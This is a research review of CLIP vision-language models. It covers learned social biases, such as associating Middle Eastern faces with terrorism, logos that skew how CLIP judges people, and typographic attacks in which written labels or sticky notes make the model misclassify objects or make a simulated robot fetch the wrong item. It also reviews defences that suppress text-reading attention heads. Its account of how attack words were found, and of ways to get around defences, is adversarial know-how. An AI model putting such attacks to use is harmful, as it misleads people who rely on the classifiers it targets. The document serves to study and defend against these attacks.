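Other researchers have found that CLIP associates some faces with terrorism, but their tests concern race more than religion. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 374 words on FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs of faces balanced by race and gender. For each word, they retrieved the 100 faces that CLIP matched most closely with a phrase such as "a photo of a terrorist". Most of the faces retrieved for that phrase were of Middle Eastern men.

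They also measured how much closer each group's faces were to a word than other people's faces were. In OpenCLIP, a version that outside researchers trained on public data, Middle Eastern faces were 1.05 standard deviations closer to "terrorist" and 1.08 closer to "jewish", while East Asian faces were 0.8 closer to "buddhist". CLIP evidently links religions to facial appearance, although a face is poor evidence of what someone believes.

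*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, a 2025 audit of multilingual CLIP models, describes this work as showing an association between Muslim identities and toxic prompts. The data don't support that description, because the face labels cover race, gender and age but not religion.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested a CLIP model that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. They found that it linked "terrorist" with Middle Eastern men more strongly than the original CLIP did.

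The captions CLIP learned from are a likely source of these associations. OpenAI hasn't released its training data, but in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined a public dataset of similar size that researchers have used to train other CLIP models. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of people in about 200 million image regions, then selected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words.

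People who looked Middle Eastern appeared in these pictures about three times as often as in the dataset overall (an increase of 206%). Black people appeared 51% more often, and White people 22% less often. The topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men included Islam, weapons and the military.

This makes the terrorism/Islam neuron easier to explain. If the same kinds of picture have captions about Islam and captions about violence, a neuron that responds to both helps CLIP find the right caption. But Girrbach and colleagues didn't test whether these captions cause religious bias in a model. They could predict 60–70% of the variation in gender bias from how often words and genders occur together in the data. The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the relevant words appeared with people who weren't White.

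### Does bias inside the model reach its output?

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues tested this step for race and gender in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025). In one experiment, they took 1,000 pictures of each of six groups, such as Black women and White men, and measured whether each picture's embedding was closer to 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 texts, out of 20,000, that best matched each picture, and averaged how positive the words in those texts were. Across 114 such analyses of three models, the correlation between the bias in the embeddings and the bias in the retrieval results averaged 0.83.

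Some of that correlation is almost inevitable, since the retrieval uses the same embeddings in which the researchers measured the bias. They acknowledge this, but point out that the strength of the link varied between groups. They also note that earlier studies found weaker or inconsistent links after a model was trained further for a particular task. So an association in CLIP's final embedding probably affects an image search that uses CLIP directly. The study didn't look at single neurons or at religion.

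Few tests from 2025 or 2026 examine religion in CLIP itself. The multilingual audit covered four CLIP models in ten languages but examined only gender and race. Newer work on religion mostly concerns multimodal language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. *VisBias* (2025) asked such models to choose among Islam, Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism, and recorded which religion they linked to which kinds of people. It found persistent religious stereotypes in leading models.

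*Melange* (2026) is much larger, with 12,640 scenarios, but every question is ambiguous. It tests whether a model guesses without enough evidence, so it can't show whether a stereotype would override clear evidence. Its pictures are also artificial, and many contain visible signs of religion that the scenarios treat as absent, so a model that names a religion may be responding to those signs.

### Logos and judgements about people

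Goh and colleagues report no harmful association for any brand neuron. The evidence about brands comes from *SLANT*, in which Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) looked for logos that change how CLIP judges something unrelated. They gathered about 87,000 images, nearly all logos, from a public dataset. They pasted each one into the top left corner of photographs of faces and counted how often CLIP then chose a particular negative adjective over a positive one, such as "greedy" over "generous". For each negative adjective, they kept the 50 logos with the largest effect and removed by hand any that depicted what the adjective describes.

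The Adidas logo, for example, made CLIP classify a person as greedy. The researchers then pasted up to four of the selected logos onto each photograph, one per corner, and averaged the results over 12 pairs of adjectives. As they added logos, CLIP's rate of choosing the negative adjective approached 100%, both for a model trained on OpenAI's data and for one trained on public data. The logos also shifted the answers of LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder.

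Logos picked at random had no significant effect, so the experiment shows that some logos carry strong, irrelevant associations, not that logos in general do. A search through 87,000 images is likely to find a few extreme cases. The test also forced CLIP to choose between two adjectives when a face offers no real evidence for either, so even a slight influence from the logo could determine the answer.

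It is also unclear whether brand neurons are involved in the effect. Qraitem and colleagues used transformer versions of CLIP and didn't trace the result to particular neurons. The logos that changed CLIP's judgement of a person included generic symbols as well as company logos, so the effect doesn't always require CLIP to recognise a brand.

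## How are neurons that read text linked to typographic attacks?

A typographic attack adds written words to a scene or picture so that a model classifies it by those words. Pen and paper are enough to carry one out. Goh and colleagues expected such attacks to work on CLIP because many of its neurons respond both to a thing and to its name. They found some of their most effective attack words by looking through the neurons.

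### How a word can change the classification

OpenAI's example is the finance neuron, unit 1330 of RN50x4, which responds to piggy banks and also to a string of three dollar signs. A linear probe that uses this neuron to recognise piggy banks can be fooled by the dollar signs alone. The probe gives class $c$ the score

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ci}\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ci}$ is the weight the class gives to that neuron and $b_c$ is a constant. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse probe for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, in which each class used only three neurons on average. The right class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images. That is poor for a modern classifier, but remarkable for three neurons per class, and it means that each neuron has a lot of influence.

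In an invented example, the piggy bank class has a weight of 2 on the finance neuron and 1 on a toy neuron. The poodle class has a weight of 2 on a dog neuron. The constants are zero.

| Picture | Finance | Toy | Dog | Piggy bank score | Poodle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piggy bank | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Poodle with dollar signs | 5 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 8 |

In the last row, the dog neuron fires as strongly as before and nothing in the picture looks like a toy. The piggy bank class still wins because the probe only adds up the evidence and can't require both of that class's neurons to fire.

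Zero-shot classification has the same weakness. If $x$ is the list of neuron activations for the image and $t$ is the embedding of a class description, CLIP's score is roughly

$$s = \frac{x^{\top} W t}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

where $W$ is a table of learned weights. For a given description, $Wt$ is a list with one weight per neuron, so the description does the job of the trained probe. (The formula ignores the way the pooling layer treats different parts of the picture.)

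### The 2021 tests

Goh and colleagues first put handwritten labels on common objects. CLIP classified an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod. To measure how often such attacks succeed, they automated them by printing a word at the same eight positions, in the same style, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. CLIP had classified 74.2% of these pictures correctly before the words were added. An attack counted as a success if it changed CLIP's top class to the target class.

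| Text | Target class | How they found the text | Pixels changed | Success with linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | inspecting neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | searching class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The paper's text gives 97% as the best result overall. In one example, CLIP classified a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times as an iPod with a probability of 95.5%, and gave "meerkat" only 0.2%. It classified a chihuahua covered with the word "pizza" as a pizza with a probability of 83.7%, but even without the added text it had given "Chihuahua" only 17.5%.

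The success rates vary a lot, and the finance neuron's dollar signs worked on just over a third of the pictures. An attack could count as a success even if CLIP had already misclassified the picture, so the rates don't measure how much accuracy fell.

Soon afterwards, Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations of the attack, but they used single examples and gave no success rates. CLIP classified an apple labeled "beetle" as a bee, the nearest match among the available classes. Adding the word "bike" in small letters to a photograph of a Model T Ford only lowered CLIP's confidence, while larger words changed its answer. On a crossword puzzle, where the false label competed with other letters, it had to be quite large to work.

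### Do the three families play a part?

Goh and colleagues found the iPod attack, used on the apple and the meerkat, by searching ImageNet's class names for short ones that worked. The same search produced "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "shark" and "library". Although the iPod is a branded product, they didn't trace the attack to a brand neuron or any other neuron. They did inspect neurons to find the attacks for piggy banks, waste containers and Siamese cats, none of which belongs to the holiday, religion or brand families.

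The results for "trash" and "meow" are better evidence that shared meaning matters, because neither word appears in the name of its target class. A linear probe also learns from labelled photographs without seeing the class names as text, so a word can raise a class's score only through neurons that were useful for recognising the photographs. But some of those photographs may contain writing. If many of the waste containers have "trash" painted on them, the probe could give weight to a neuron that responds only to the written word.

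The three families could plausibly be open to the same attack. ImageNet has classes for mosques and Christmas stockings, so someone could write "Islam" or "Christmas" on pictures of dogs and see whether the classifier chooses those classes. They could then set the suspected religion or holiday neuron to zero and repeat the attack. If this lowered the success rate much more than zeroing random neurons did, the word must have worked largely through that neuron. If the success rate barely changed, other neurons must represent enough of the word's meaning to fool the classifier. Goh and colleagues report no such test for any of the three families.

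The evidence on logos is also indirect. Noever and Noever showed CLIP a Hawaiian Airlines logo with and without the company's name, and CLIP linked it to planes only when the name was included. In that one case, CLIP seems to have relied on the words rather than the emblem.

### Naming the colour of a word

Goh and colleagues compared typographic attacks to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's letters when the word names a different colour. They asked CLIP to classify such words by the colour of their letters and found a very high error rate. CLIP can't take longer over a hard case as a person can, so any conflict between the word and its colour has to show up as errors.

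*Color in Visual-Language Models* repeated the test on a larger scale, with 495,000 pictures of colour names in varying fonts, sizes and positions. On a white background, CLIP gave the colour of the letters for 16.7% of the pictures and the colour the word named for 81.1%. On coloured backgrounds, it gave the colour of the letters for 2.4%, the colour named for 59.5% and the background colour for 38.0%. The share of correct answers stayed between 0.8% and 2.4% across five wordings of the question.

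CLIP can recognise colours well. In the same study, it correctly named the colour of a simple shape 83.4% of the time when neither the shape nor the background was black, white or grey. Letters cover less of the picture than a solid shape, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

The study also looked for the neurons behind these errors. It found that neurons that respond to a particular colour word, whatever the colour of its letters, become more common in deeper layers. It didn't switch any of them off, so it doesn't show that they cause the errors.

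### Handwritten notes and a simulated robot

The 2021 test used printed words, which CLIP reads best. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested real handwriting. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The 1,162 pictures include 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers also made a version with the writing covered up and another with the same words in a printed font.

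Each model had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 models, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The accuracy of OpenAI's RN50 fell from 97.8% to 36.6%, so it chose the word on the note more often than the object. With a printed font, its accuracy fell further, to 22.4%. So the printed words in the 2021 test probably made CLIP look somewhat more vulnerable than handwritten ones would have.

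The training data makes a big difference. The same transformer design, ViT-L/14, scored 40.1% on the handwritten notes when trained on OpenAI's data and 74.7% when trained on a public dataset.

Chatbots that accept images had the same problem to varying degrees. Versions of LLaVA, which use an OpenAI image encoder that scored 33.9% by itself, reached 58.4% with a small language model and 84.9% with a much larger one. The encoder must therefore pass on a good deal of information about the object even when its own top answer is the written word. GPT-4o scored 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1%, compared with more than 99% for both when the writing was covered. (Newer models have since replaced both.)

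A wrong label matters more if a machine acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested a robot that had to fetch and deliver an object in a simulated home, where they had placed stickers with the name of that object. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). It took the sticker in 37 of those trials and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. CLIP's mistake went into the robot's map of the home, and the robot didn't check again before picking anything up.

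The study is good evidence of how an error can spread through a robot, but weak evidence about robots that people use. The researchers added CLIP to the robot's software, which originally recognised objects with a different system that they say isn't vulnerable to written words. Of 1,199 trials without an attack, they kept only the 10 that the robot completed and the 49 in which it failed only at the last step.

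### Where transformer versions of CLIP read

A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches plus one extra position, the class token, which collects information about the whole image and becomes its embedding. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes how much one position should take from each of the others. Recent work has found that a small number of these heads account for much of the model's ability to read text in images.

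Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for the layers where information about written words appears. They printed false labels on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and, at each layer, trained one linear probe to identify the object and another to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half. By the final layer, the probe identified the word more than 99% of the time.

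They then scored each head by how much of the class token's attention went to text:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{j \in M} A_{h,j}(x)}{\sum_{j} A_{h,j}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,j}(x)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to patch $j$ of picture $x$, and $M$ is the set of patches that contain text. The score was calculated using 10,000 photographs with words added at the bottom. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored much higher than the rest. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also responded strongly to some ordinary photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags.

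They blocked heads from passing information to the class token, one after another, starting with the highest-scoring head. They kept a head switched off if that improved accuracy on the attacked pictures, and stopped when accuracy on clean pictures fell by a percentage point. This switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest. Accuracy on the attacked ImageNet pictures rose by up to 22 points, while accuracy on the clean ones fell by less than one. In a model for diagnosing skin cancer, false labels had cut accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the defence raised it back to 81.4%.

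They also varied the heads' attention without switching the heads off. The attack grew weaker as they moved attention away from the patches, and stronger as they moved it back. This is direct evidence that the heads help cause the errors. The 2021 study has no such evidence for any neuron. But the result doesn't apply directly to RN50x4, where the neurons that respond to words are in a convolutional layer before the only attention step, so the reading must happen before that step.

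### Finding the reading heads without labels

A head can look at text without passing on anything about it. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, proposed a score that takes account of both. They choose a random direction $u$ in a head's output and calculate how much the output along $u$ would change if the head attended slightly more to patch $j$:

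$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

$A_j$ is the attention on the patch, $V_j$ is how much the patch contributes along $u$, and $F$ is the average contribution of all patches, weighted by attention. The result is large when the head attends to a patch that contributes more than average. For each head, the method compares text patches with other patches over many random directions, then suppresses the heads that stand out in their layer. The search needs 1,280 pictures with added text but no labels for the pictures' content, and takes less than a minute per model.

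They compared the two ways of choosing heads, using the same small amount of data for each. The table gives average accuracy for five sizes of CLIP on three existing sets of attacked pictures, a new set made with an image editor, and clean pictures.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | New set | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Heads chosen by attention | 67.0% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
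| Heads chosen by the new score | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

In November the same group published a second method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). They trained a sparse dictionary in which each component belongs to a single head, then checked how similar the pictures that activate each component are. The pictures that activate a Siamese cat component look alike, but those that activate a reading component may have only the writing in common. One reading component responded to "Tamron", a brand of camera lens, and to "Tabor". It seems to respond to the spelling, though someone who saw only the Tamron pictures could easily have called it a brand neuron.

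This method raised accuracy by up to 46.9 points. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 0.4 to 1.0 points on average, depending on how the heads were scored, though the largest model lost 2.9 points with one of the scores. When a head was suppressed only if its output for a picture was unusually strong compared with its output for pictures without text, the largest model lost only 0.4 points, but the defence was weaker. On the Disentangling pictures, for example, average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.8%.

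It isn't clear that the November method is better than the simpler one from July. The July method has higher average accuracy on RTA-100 and PAINT, but the two papers give different averages for the undefended models on Disentangling (51.3% and 45.6%), so small differences between their results may not mean much.

### What the defences cost

The main drawback is that the defended models get worse at reading, which their accuracy on clean photographs of objects doesn't show. On a word-recognition test, Hufe and colleagues' defended models scored between 8 and 30 points lower than the originals. The smallest model's accuracy fell from about 55.5% to 25.0% when it had to pick the right word from a short list. Such a model would presumably also be worse at recognising a brand from the name on a shop front, or a holiday from the words on a greeting card.

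Hufe and colleagues tested a cruder defence, which used a text detector to find any writing in a picture and then blurred it. On the attacked ImageNet pictures, this gave higher accuracy than switching off heads at all five model sizes (79.6% against 68.8% in one case), and it changed accuracy on clean pictures by no more than 0.3 points. However, the detector has to run on every picture, while switching off heads adds no work once someone has found them.

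Hufe and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to get around their defence. They argue such attacks aren't feasible, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written words. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions, much as Goh and colleagues searched through class names.

The defences may also do little for chatbots, many of which use information from all the patches, not just the class token. In July, Liu and colleagues entirely switched off reading heads in the image encoders of seven such models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. Accuracy on questions about attacked pictures rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points.
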